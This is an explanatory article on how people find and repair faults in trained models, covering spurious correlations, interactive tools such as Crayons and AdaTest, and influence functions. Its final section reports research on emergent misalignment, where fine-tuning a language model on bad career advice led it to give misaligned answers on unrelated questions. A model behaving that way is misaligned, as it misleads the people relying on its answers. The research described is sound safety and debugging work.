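# How people debug and steer trained models through training data and model internals, and why failures are hard to understand

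## What does it mean to debug a trained model without being an expert?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting software, called a model, can sort email, tag photographs, recommend films or write text. Models make mistakes, some of them systematic, and debugging a model means finding such a mistake and changing the model so that the mistake stops. Programmers debug ordinary software, but the person best placed to notice a model's mistake is often a non-expert, meaning someone without formal training in machine learning. That person may know the subject matter very well, like a biochemist looking at groups of proteins or a vet looking at photographs of cattle. Since the early 2000s, researchers in human-computer interaction have built tools intended to let non-experts fix models themselves.

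### How a classifier learns the wrong thing

Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose somebody wants a classifier that tells cows from camels, and collects 1,000 photographs, each labeled with the right answer. The classifier contains a large set of numbers, its weights, which start at more or less arbitrary values. A training program runs a photograph through the classifier, compares the answer with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error called the loss. It repeats this many times for all the photographs. Nobody gives the program a definition of a cow, so the model can learn to use any property of the photographs that helps to lower the loss. A property the model uses is called an input feature.

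Now suppose the collection looks like this:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

A model that looks only at the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right and all 50 mismatched ones wrong, for a score of 95%. The usual check, testing on photographs held back from training, is unlikely to reveal this because those photographs have the same mix, so the model again scores about 95%. In a place where half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, the same model scores 50%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy always equals the share of photographs in which animal and background match, so the 95% reflects how often they match in this collection, not how well the model recognises animals.

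Grass is a spurious correlation here, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) presented this example, though not these counts, as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Applying that definition requires knowledge of the world, because nothing in the 1,000 photographs marks grass as the wrong clue and the hump as the right one. Somebody has to supply that knowledge, but they do not need to be a machine-learning expert.

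Training settles on the background even though the animal's shape would give a perfect score. Background colour is a very easy signal, and relying on it barely hurts the loss, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). A model has to assemble a shape from many pixels, across poses and distances, whereas it can read a patch of green almost directly from the raw pixel values. Once the model has learned the background rule, only 50 photographs in 1,000 still push training away from it.

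Real systems behave similarly. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. The researchers then trained a network on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras. It misclassified 19% of new animal photographs from those cameras and 41% of photographs from nine cameras not used in training. Lighting and viewpoint also differ between cameras, so the background may not explain the whole gap.

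A closer match to the cows and camels is Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 (again 5%) have mismatched birds and backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary image network on it and measured 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network therefore used the background a good deal but not exclusively, so the all-or-nothing cow classifier is a simplification. When they removed all the mismatched images from training, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 33.4%, well below guessing. Large general-purpose models also had trouble. Qwen3-VL-Thinking reached 70.6% on its worst combination, even when told to ignore the background. CLIP, an older model that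 matches images to text, reached 31.5%, but its overall accuracy was only 60%, so it may simply have been poor at recognizing these birds.

### Why nobody can look up the fault

In a conventional program, a programmer could search for the line that turns green into "cow" and delete it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts ordinary software, which does something because a human specifically programmed it to, with large generative models, which contain vast matrices of billions of numbers. These models are much bigger than a cow classifier, but faults are hard to locate even in quite small networks.

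A toy version makes it plainer. Suppose the classifier computed a single score,

score = *a* × background + *b* × shape,

where background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, shape is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's, and a positive score means "cow". The faulty model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and anybody could mend it by swapping the two. A real network has no weight with the name "background" on it. Many weights contribute to the preference for grass, and the same weights contribute to other things, including correct answers.

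Besides its weights, a network has activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, the activations differ for every photograph. An activation that is high for sandy scenes and low for others may be a clue to what the network is using, if someone has a way to see it.

### The slow cycle and the fast one

Traditionally, a non-expert who spots a fault in a model has to ask a machine-learning practitioner to fix it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual process. Practitioners work with subject experts to choose features, try out algorithms, tune settings and sometimes collect more data. Both groups then study the results, and the practitioners start again. One round can change the model drastically and in several ways at once. In one project, practitioners were grouping protein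 structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small. The practitioners would then adjust the parameters to address the objections, recompute the groups and call another meeting. This process frustrated the practitioners enough that they wrote new algorithms meant to let people try many groupings in a single sitting.

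This second way of working is called interactive machine learning. A person builds or changes a model through quick cycles of giving input, letting the model update and seeing the result. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates as rapid (the model changes as soon as the user acts), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model much). This is attractive for debugging because people see the effect of an action soon after they take it. Someone who adds three photographs and sees different behaviour a second later has some reason to connect the two, which is hard to do after a month in which a team altered the data, the features and the algorithm.

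The fast cycle also has problems. In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) compare it to pushing an object of high or varying inertia along a path. A single push may barely move the object, or not move it at all, so progress takes a series of pushes. They add that users can be inconsistent teachers, that a model may respond in ways the user can't predict, and that training has no natural end point because perfect accuracy may be impossible or even undesirable.

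### Crayons, an early example

A tool called Crayons introduced many researchers to the idea. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), Fails and Olsen wanted to let interface designers with no knowledge of image processing build programs that respond to a camera, for instance by following a hand. Such a program needs a classifier that decides whether each pixel is skin or background. They wrote that a hand-made classifier could take weeks or months of adjustment to get working.

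In Crayons, the designer paints over a few pixels in one colour to mark them as skin and a few in another to mark them as background. The software trains a classifier on those pixels and shows its classification of the whole image as a translucent tint over the photograph. If the tint spills past the edge of the hand, the designer paints a correction there and trains again. Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take one to three seconds, which ruled out the neural networks of the time. They instead used a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on measurements of the image, with about 175 measurements per pixel, mostly colour values of the pixel and of square patches around it. The software also took shortcuts in choosing the tests to save time. This made each tree somewhat worse, but designers were expected to compensate by correcting faster.

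In the evaluation, five briefly trained users built classifiers for four tasks and kept working until the result agreed with a careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels. The skin classifier took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average and 7 minutes at most; the laser spot classifier took 39 seconds on average. Users who painted a little at a time and frequently checked the result finished sooner than those who painted laboriously between rounds. Four of the five said they had mainly watched for what the classifier was getting right and wrong. Fails and Olsen say that five users are too few for statistical significance, and no group built the same classifiers by hand for comparison. The hand labelling also covered the training images, so the 98% agreement is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would do on new ones.

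Crayons suits this sort of repair unusually well because users can see a wrong pixel at a glance, next to correct ones, and fix it by painting over it. The cow classifier's errors are harder to see because they are scattered through a collection of photographs, and each appears only as a single wrong word. But Crayons measured colour and not shape, so no amount of painting could teach it to tell one hand gesture from another.

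### Three places to intervene

Painting corrections is a way to change the training examples. For the cow classifier, this would mean adding photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, then training again.

People want to do more than that when they can respond freely. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which participants could give any feedback they liked on paper mock-ups of an email classifier explaining its decisions. The roughly 500 pieces of feedback included suggestions for other features and requests to give a feature more or less importance. Correcting explanations lets users give this kind of feedback. The system shows what it based an answer on, and the user can object to that basis as well as to the answer. EluciDebug, a tool for sorting text messages, works this way. A cow classifier with such an interface might highlight the sand, and the user would mark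 it as irrelevant.

A person can also change the model's internal parts. If a component responds to sand, they could turn it down, either permanently or only during a run. Changing activations during a run to change the output is called steering.

Whichever route a person takes, they can check whether the repair worked by live testing, which means giving the model a new input and looking at its answer. A sensible test here would include a photograph of a cow on a beach that was not among those added, and a few of cows on grass to check that the model still gets them right.

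What someone can try when debugging a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. Black-box access means giving the system inputs and seeing its outputs. White-box access means full access to the system, including its weights and activations, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two and covers many arrangements in which a person can see, and perhaps change, selected parts of the system. An interface that shows a non-expert a dozen named components with a slider for each would count. The meaning of "grey-box" varies, however. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to describe the access of a company that holds the logs and prompts of a model it has deployed but sees none of the model's internals.

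Training data fits awkwardly into this scheme. Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. A Crayons user has a black-box view, seeing only images and the classifier's outputs, but has complete control over the training examples. Someone with all the cow classifier's weights but no photographs of cows on sand may be less able to fix their model than the Crayons user.

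### Noticing, repairing and understanding

A person can notice that a model fails, repair the failure, and know its cause. These tend to happen together in ordinary programming, since it is hard to fix a line of code without finding it, but in machine learning it is quite easy to do one without the others.

When a classifier labels a brown cow on a beach as a camel, what a user concludes from the failure depends on their mental model, the internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. One user may decide that the classifier has trouble with brown coats, another that it relies on the sand. Both explanations fit the photograph, but the first user would expect the classifier to label a black cow on a beach correctly, and the second would expect it to fail. Asking people for such predictions is one way to find out what they have understood.

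A user's mistaken idea of what is wrong with a model can survive an attempted repair. Suppose the first user adds 50 photographs of brown cows, all on grass, and retrains the model, but it still relies only on the background. It now gets 1,000 of 1,050 photographs right, so its accuracy on the collection rises from 95% to 95.2% even though the fault remains.

A user can also repair a model without understanding why it failed. Someone who collects the photographs a classifier gets wrong, and adds more like them to the training data, will gather cows on sand and camels on grass, and may fix the fault without thinking about backgrounds. That user would have no particular reason to worry that the classifier might fail on a cow in snow. Crayons users similarly brought their classifiers to 98% agreement without needing to know which of the 175 measurements the decision trees had picked.

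Knowing the cause of a failure doesn't guarantee a repair either, even for experts. Everybody who works on Waterbirds knows that models rely too much on the background. But when Roder and Schweighofer withheld the images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, Group DRO, a training method designed to protect the worst-performing group, reached 27.6% on the worst combination of bird and background, no better than the 33.4% of ordinary training. It had no mismatched examples to learn from. The best method in that setting created them by cutting out the birds and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

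## How do people find out where a model fails?

People have to find a model's failures before they can repair them. One way is live testing, or live evaluation, in which a tester uses the model's response to each input to choose the next one. This needs only black-box access. The usual alternative is to compute a score from labelled examples, but a classifier that looked only at grass and sand could score 95% this way.

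### Playing a model and scoring it

The Wekinator is a program for building gesture-controlled musical instruments. A musician makes a gesture in front of a webcam or with a sensor, tells the software which sound or label should go with it, and repeats this for a few more gestures. The model trains in a few seconds, and the musician can then move freely and hear or see how it responds.

Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, followed three sets of users. Seven composers met weekly for ten weeks. Twenty-one students, most of whom knew only the basics of machine learning, used the program for a course assignment. A professional cellist with sensors in her bow built eight classifiers for properties such as the bow's direction and position.

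The Wekinator can also compute a cross-validation score, which estimates how well a model will do on new inputs when the only labelled examples are those collected for training. With 100 recorded gestures, the software might set aside 20, train on the other 80, and count how many of the 20 the model labels correctly. It repeats this with a different 20 each time until every gesture has been tested once, then averages the five results. Each gesture is tested on a model that wasn't trained on it. But the test gestures come from the same collection as the training gestures, so the score can mislead in the same way as the cow classifier's 95%.

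Users mostly preferred to test their models by playing with them live rather than by running cross-validation. The composers never ran cross-validation. The students ran it once per task on average and tried their models live 4.8 times. The cellist averaged 1.8 cross-validation runs and 5.4 live trials, though the researchers had asked her to try every new model at least once so that she could rate it.

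The users judged models by more than the number of mistakes. The cellist forgave errors that a human cellist might easily make. She disliked a classifier whose output flickered between two labels as the bow moved from one position to the next, and cared more that the label switched cleanly than exactly where it switched. She also watched a display of the probability the model gave to each label, and wasn't satisfied when the correct label only narrowly beat the wrong ones. The composers, who wanted new instruments, often liked it when a model did something unexpected.

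After playing with each model, the cellist rated it from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy in the six tasks for which she had trained at least three versions. Her ratings tended to rise with accuracy in two tasks, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.93, but to fall with it in the other four, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.74. These are one person's ratings of a handful of models, so the exact values don't mean much, but the researchers could see what had gone wrong. In an early training set for bow position, every example of one position had the wrong label. The set was easy to learn, so the model scored well even though it was useless to play. In other tasks, the cellist had probably varied something else along with the gesture, such as the string.

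Suppose the cellist trains a model to detect bow direction, but records every up-bow on one string and every down-bow on another. A model that detects only the string gets 100% in cross-validation, because the recordings set aside for testing have the same pairing. She discovers the fault the first time she plays an up-bow on the other string. If she then records both directions on both strings, the task becomes harder and the score might fall to 90%, although the model is now much better. The cellist found the problems in all four tasks by playing, then fixed them and rated the final models 10.

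Sometimes the user changed instead of the model. When a classifier kept confusing two bouncing bow strokes, the cellist re-examined her technique, decided she was playing one stroke too much like the other, and corrected it. Twelve of the students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because their first choices didn't work or because the model did something useful with a new gesture. This is fine for an instrument, but it makes a user's satisfaction weak evidence that the model was fixed, since the user may have changed the goal.

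### When people look only at the percentage

The musicians were going to use their own models, and they could produce a realistic new input by moving an arm. Many people who build models start from a dataset and can't produce new inputs so easily. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 people without formal training in machine learning who were building models for their own purposes, and 10 of the consultants some of them had hired. They also surveyed 98 other non-experts. Most of the non-experts were trained software engineers.

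Almost all of them treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and most considered the job finished once it was high enough. None mentioned overfitting, which happens when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In several cases, people put a model into use because the percentage looked good, unaware that the model was probably overfitted or biased. Yang and colleagues don't count these cases, and they recruited partly through online forums and mailing lists, so it is hard to know how common the problem was. The consultants were warier and watched the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks after deployment.

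A limited check can be enough for a model with a narrow use. One developer trained a model to recognise household sounds, such as the ding of his microwave. It worked only in his home, which was the only place he needed it.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues suggested that a tool should have people pick test cases before training begins, warn them if the selection is lopsided, and then show the model's answer to each case alongside any overall score. They did not test the idea.

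### Choosing which cases to check

When a classifier has sorted a thousand emails by topic, a user may be willing to check only ten. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways for software to rank the messages and suggest which to check. The software put one of these groups first: the messages on which the classifier was least confident, those least similar to the training messages, or those with the fewest words that help to tell topics apart.

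In simulations, the rankings were very good at finding errors. One classifier mislabeled only 3.5% of news stories overall, but it had mislabeled 63% of the low-confidence stories picked for checking. The picks a person might make by intuition usually exposed no more errors than random picks. One such pick is the most typical message for each topic, which even a poor classifier tends to get right.

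The researchers then recruited 48 people with little or no background in computer science. Each person spent ten minutes with each version of the tool, looking for errors in a set of 200 messages. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each set contained about 30 errors.

| Messages suggested first | Average errors found | People who found one hard error |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 6.5 | not reported |
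| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Least similar to training messages | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Fewest informative words | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |

The suggestions clearly helped, though even with the best version, users found fewer than half of the errors in ten minutes. The versions with suggestions also applied a user's judgment of one message to similar messages, so the ranking may not account for all of the improvement.

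The hard error in the last column was a two-line message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, which the classifier had labeled as computers with high confidence instead of religion. Ranking by low confidence will almost certainly miss errors like this, because it puts the cases where the classifier is unsure first. The ranking by words put the message near the top because it contained hardly any informative words. This is only one message, but confident errors matter because users get no warning of them. Groce and colleagues hoped to combine the rankings in future.

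Disagreement between models can also reveal errors. If one model detects a worker in a video frame and another classifies the frame as having no worker, one of them must be wrong. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, had ten employees of a technology company use database queries to search for models' errors on video from a construction site. Ten others could also use a timeline of the models' predictions and a plot of one model's predictions against another's. The second group found more errors, and of more varied kinds, in models that were all over 90% accurate.

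### Writing tests with a language model

All these aids search existing inputs. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which generates new ones. The user starts with a few test sentences on a topic and a rule about how the model should or shouldn't respond to them. A language model, GPT-3 in the experiments, receives several of these sentences and writes dozens more like them. AdaTest runs the new sentences through the model under test and shows the user the few that fail or come closest to failing. The user discards any invalid sentences, and the rest become examples for the next round.

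One user tested a commercial classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The classifier correctly gave "This is not good" a zero probability of being positive. Over several rounds, the user kept suggested sentences that scored higher, from 0.28 for one about pizza to 0.6 for one about Thai escargot and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which was a clear error. The user didn't have to come up with any of these later sentences.

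Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write tests from templates. Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for acceptable political comments that a moderation model wrongly rated as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed comments themselves and watched the rating change with each keystroke. They always used AdaTest second, so practice accounts for some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice made them at most 2.5 times faster, which would leave a fourfold improvement from AdaTest.

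Half of the 24 people were progressives and half were conservatives, and each also wrote comments on behalf of the other side. Six more people then judged whether they might appropriately post the comments written on behalf of their own side. They accepted twice as many from writers who shared their politics as from writers who were pretending to. Even with a language model supplying the sentences, people were poor at testing for a group they didn't belong to.

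In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended the tool so that users could describe the kind of test they wanted in ordinary words. One specialist in algorithmic harms noticed that a classifier had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The specialist guessed that a cheerful first half might outweigh a gloomy second half, which could be tested with more sentences of the same form. Six industry practitioners later used the finished tool for half an hour each and found about 0.8 failures a minute. The language model generated most of the failing tests, but at first the practitioners drew heavily on their own lives for ideas. For example, one began with arithmetic because there was a children's maths textbook nearby.

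### When the tester's standard moves

Rastogi and colleagues also gave users a "Not sure" button beside "Pass" and "Fail", partly because people's idea of a correct answer changes as they label. On average, practitioners who tested a question-answering system marked about 6 of their 47 saved tests "Not sure". One practitioner had asked what 4 times 8 is if 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27. The system answered 32, and it isn't obvious whether that should pass.

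This problem is common with open-ended text. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for people who use language models to score texts, describes users discovering and revising their criteria as they read outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Users may therefore not have all their criteria yet when a form asks for them in advance. Yang and colleagues recommended choosing test cases before training, but those cases will probably need review later for the same reason.

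Drift also makes it hard to compare ratings over time. If somebody rates a system's ideas 5 out of 10 one month and an updated system's ideas 6 the next, the system may have improved or the person may have become more generous. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) separates the two by having people rate the same control idea in both rounds and subtracting any change in that rating from the later scores. If the control idea's rating also rose from 5 to 6, the corrected improvement is zero.

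A language model used in place of inconsistent human judges may not follow the marking criteria closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the criterion for judging each answer while leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped for every pair of original and reversed criteria, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

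People can also correct a judge of this kind. Participants in the user study of *Evalet* (2025) rewrote a judge's criteria and added examples to stop particular errors. *Evalet* measured success by applying each person's new criteria three times to each of ten other outputs per task, all known to trigger common errors. This is a better test than checking whether the judge now gets the original case right.

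A chatbot can also change during a conversation, so a tester's early impression may be out of date by the end. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) studies how closely a person's expectation of a model matches a measurement of it, which is called calibration. The researchers compare users' ratings of the chatbot's traits with scores for its behaviour at the start, at the end and on average. If a user's final rating matches the starting score but not the ending one, the user has probably missed the change.

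None of these studies had people test agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Live evaluation looks much harder for agents, because a tester may have to wait an hour for one result, while a cellist could try hundreds of bow strokes in that time.

### Faults behind correct answers

Most of these methods direct people to a model's wrong answers. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, planted faults in a classifier of ten bird species, including some that produced no wrong answers in testing. Cacti appeared in every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker and in no others, so the model learned to identify the bird by the cactus. This fault caused errors in testing because some test photographs of the woodpecker had no cactus. The model also relied on water to recognise hooded mergansers, but this fault caused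 no errors because the test photographs had water in them too.

Eighteen machine-learning practitioners, six of whom had built at most one image model, each spent an hour looking for the faults. They had more than black-box access. Besides a table of which species the model confused, they could see heat maps of the pixels that influenced an answer and lists of the features the model used most often, described in words such as "cactus".

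Two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded. On average, participants identified about 3.5 faults along with suitable remedies. The successful ones worked in different ways, but they typically opened a pair of species that the model confused, compared photographs it got right with ones it got wrong, and guessed which feature was responsible. They then checked the guess against more photographs or the overall lists. In one case, finding the fault took both the lists, which showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks, and the heat map for a misclassified American goldfinch, which showed a reddish patch caused by the brightness of the picture. Participants also used notes on what a bird expert would look for, which helped them tell a sensible feature from a bad one.

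Some participants who did badly had little experience with image models and didn't know where to begin. Three highly experienced participants found fewer than two faults each because they didn't want to examine the model's features this way. One participant decided from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, looked for more pictures that supported this, and stopped there. Everyone had the same explanation displays, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults people would have found without them.

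Participants generally didn't think to look for faults behind correct answers until the researchers prompted them, though a few found one while investigating something else. A live test could expose the merganser fault quite easily, with a photograph of the bird on dry land, but someone first has to suspect that the water is influencing the model's answer.

### Rare failures and unknown causes

The hardest failure in the bird experiment was a single image of a lesser goldfinch that the model had labelled a hairy woodpecker. Only two participants, both very experienced with image models, suggested a plausible cause. The others had no similar errors to compare it with. Some of the less experienced participants thought such rare failures weren't worth debugging. More experienced participants pointed out that an error can be rare in a test set only because the set contains few pictures of that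 kind, and that it can still do harm.

Live testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, a person who tries 50 random inputs has a 95% chance (0.999 to the power of 50) of seeing no failure. They would need to try about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, people choose their inputs, and someone with a good hunch can find a rare failure on the first attempt. But a run of successes is then evidence mainly about the situations the person thought to try.

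The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the failure is easy to reproduce. One of the classifiers that Ribeiro and Lundberg tested labelled "I really liked this place" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral. The sentences differ by only one letter, so the comparison shows that the tense matters here, but it doesn't show why. Perhaps the training reviews were mostly in the past tense, or perhaps the classifier treats "like" differently because the word has other uses. Each explanation would call for different new training examples.

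The people searching the construction video had the same difficulty. Song and colleagues sorted the reasons the searchers gave for the models' errors into 11 patterns, including motion blur and missing colour. These reasons were guesses from looking at pictures. A blurred frame may also be dark, or show a worker half hidden behind a machine, and either could have caused the error. To test the guess about blur, someone could take a sharp frame that the model gets right, blur it without changing anything else, and check whether the model now gets it wrong.

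## How do people repair a model by changing its training examples?

People can often repair a model's failure by changing the training examples and training again, without directly editing the model's internals. They can correct labels, add or remove examples, make some examples count more than others, or write copies of examples with small changes that make a different label correct.

### Five changes to the training data

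Only 50 of the cow classifier's 1,000 photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Suppose each of these mismatched photographs gets a weight of 19, so that a mistake on one adds as much to the loss as the same mistake on 19 ordinary photographs. (These example weights are separate from the weights inside the model.) The 50 photographs now have a total weight of 50 × 19 = 950, the same as all the others combined. The background rule is right on 950 out of a weighted total of 1,900, or 50%, which is no better than guessing. A model that uses the animal's shape still scores 100%, so a model can no longer do well by relying on the background.

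Adding 450 cows on sand and 450 camels on grass would also bring the background rule's accuracy down to 50%, but somebody has to find or take the new photographs. Removing 900 of the matched photographs would do the same by leaving 25 of each combination, but it throws away 90% of the collection. Reweighting takes almost no extra work, but it gives the model no new information. A large network might memorise the 50 mismatched photographs and go on using the background for everything else. It would then do perfectly in training and still fail on a new cow on a beach. Reweighting also can't help if the collection has no mismatched photographs.

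Relabelling does nothing for the cow classifier, because every label is already right. It was the right repair for the cellist's mislabelled bow position.

Changing a training example just enough to change its correct label is easiest with text. A classifier that rated "I really liked this place" positive, but the same sentence in the present tense neutral, may have learned to associate the past tense with praise. To break that link, someone could add "I never liked this place" to the training data, labeled negative. Both sentences are in the past tense, so a model that used only tense would give them the same label and score 50% on any collection of such pairs. Changing photographs this way requires image editing, although software can generate some counterexamples from a user's corrected explanations.

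### When the labeller's categories move

Relabelling is harder when people are still working out what their categories mean. *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes someone building a classifier to find book reviews on the web. The first version keeps returning magazine reviews, and the builder decides that these should count after all. Much of the labelled data may now be wrong, although nobody made a mistake at the time. This resembles criteria drift, except that here the changing criteria affect the training data.

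Changing the definition of a label is usually slow, because someone has to write new instructions and send the data back to the labellers. With ICE, a tool for people with no machine-learning expertise, one person labels the data, chooses the features and checks the errors. That person can see old labels next to the model's predictions and edit the labels at any time.

Finding the labels to edit can still be tedious. Suppose somebody labels the first few water buffalo as cows, later decides that they don't count, and labels the rest as not cows. The labels are now inconsistent, and the early buffalo are scattered among hundreds of other animals. Structured labelling, which Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2014, lets people sort examples into groups they create within each category. The labeller could have put the buffalo in their own group from the start, then moved the whole group after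 changing their mind.

### Tracing an error to the examples behind it

Anyone can pick out a cow on sand. In many collections, however, a person has a wrong answer, thousands of examples, and no idea which of them led to it. One could remove a single example, retrain, see whether the answer changes, and do this for every example in turn, but a collection of 20,000 would need 20,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on the loss for a test input *t* is

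influence(*z*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. It lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast that loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. An example the model already fits very well has a gradient near zero, so it has little influence.

H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying the push from *z* by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into a movement of the weights. The weights move a long way in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because moving there has little effect on the loss for the other examples, and they barely move where it curves steeply.

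∇L(*t*) is the gradient of the loss on the test input. The raised T means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the weights' movement and adding up the products, which gives the change in the test loss. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient.

A negative score means giving *z* more weight would lower the test loss, so *z* helps with this input, and a positive score means *z* hurts. Dividing the score by the number of training examples and reversing the sign gives the estimated effect of removing *z*. Some later papers, including *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), define the score with the opposite sign.

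Suppose a model has one weight, which it uses as its prediction for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. It has 100 training values with an average of 5, so training sets the weight to 5, and H is 1. The gradient is 5 − 8 = −3 for a training value of 8, and 5 − 6 = −1 for a test value of 6. The influence is −(−1) × 1 × (−3) = −3. It is negative because the training value helps, by pulling the prediction up towards 6. The estimated increase in test loss from removing that value is 3/100, or 0.030. The actual increase, after recomputing the average without it, is 0.031.

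Koh and Liang tried the method on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, with about 20,000 patients in the training set. Only 3 of the 24 children in the set had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 had been, and the new model wrongly predicted readmission for many children. Reading the model's weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences for one misclassified child, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

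This shows where to look, but not how to repair the model. The three readmitted children contributed most to the error, even though their labels were correct. The proper repair is to add more children to the training data, because deleting these three would leave the model with only one child to learn from.

Influence can also help people find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam filter's training emails, then simulated an inspector who checked the emails one at a time and corrected every flipped label they reached, though a human inspector would presumably miss some. The simulated inspector repaired the data with fewer checks when starting with the most influential emails than when starting with those with the highest loss or going in random order.

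### Why the formula is only approximate

The derivation assumes that training has found the single lowest point of the loss. A large network has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. H may then have no usable inverse, which leaves the formula undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains. H is also very large, with a trillion entries for a model with a million weights. Researchers therefore approximate H and add a small constant, called damping, so that H can be inverted. With such corrections, Koh and Liang's estimates for a small image network of 2,616 weights had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) likewise found the estimates fairly accurate for small networks, but often wrong for large ones such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

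In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the discrepancy between influence estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch starts with random weights and may end at a different low point of the loss, whereas the formula starts from the model's existing weights. A damping term in the formula keeps the estimate close to those weights. And if the first training run stopped early, a second, longer run changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates closely match how the model would change if it lost the example while its predictions stayed near their present values. The estimates are still useful for finding suspicious examples, but somebody who deletes those examples has to retrain and test the model to learn what the deletion did.

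### Tracing a language model's behaviour

Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a model's behavior. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made them workable for large language models by approximating the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Recent work has applied them to fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller set of examples that developers usually use to shape a model's final behavior. Tracing behavior to fine-tuning examples has become more pressing because training on narrowly bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can make a model misbehave on quite different subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

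In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model judged about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a general set of questions to be misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the training, with 12 runs for each way of choosing which examples to remove. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the most influential examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%.

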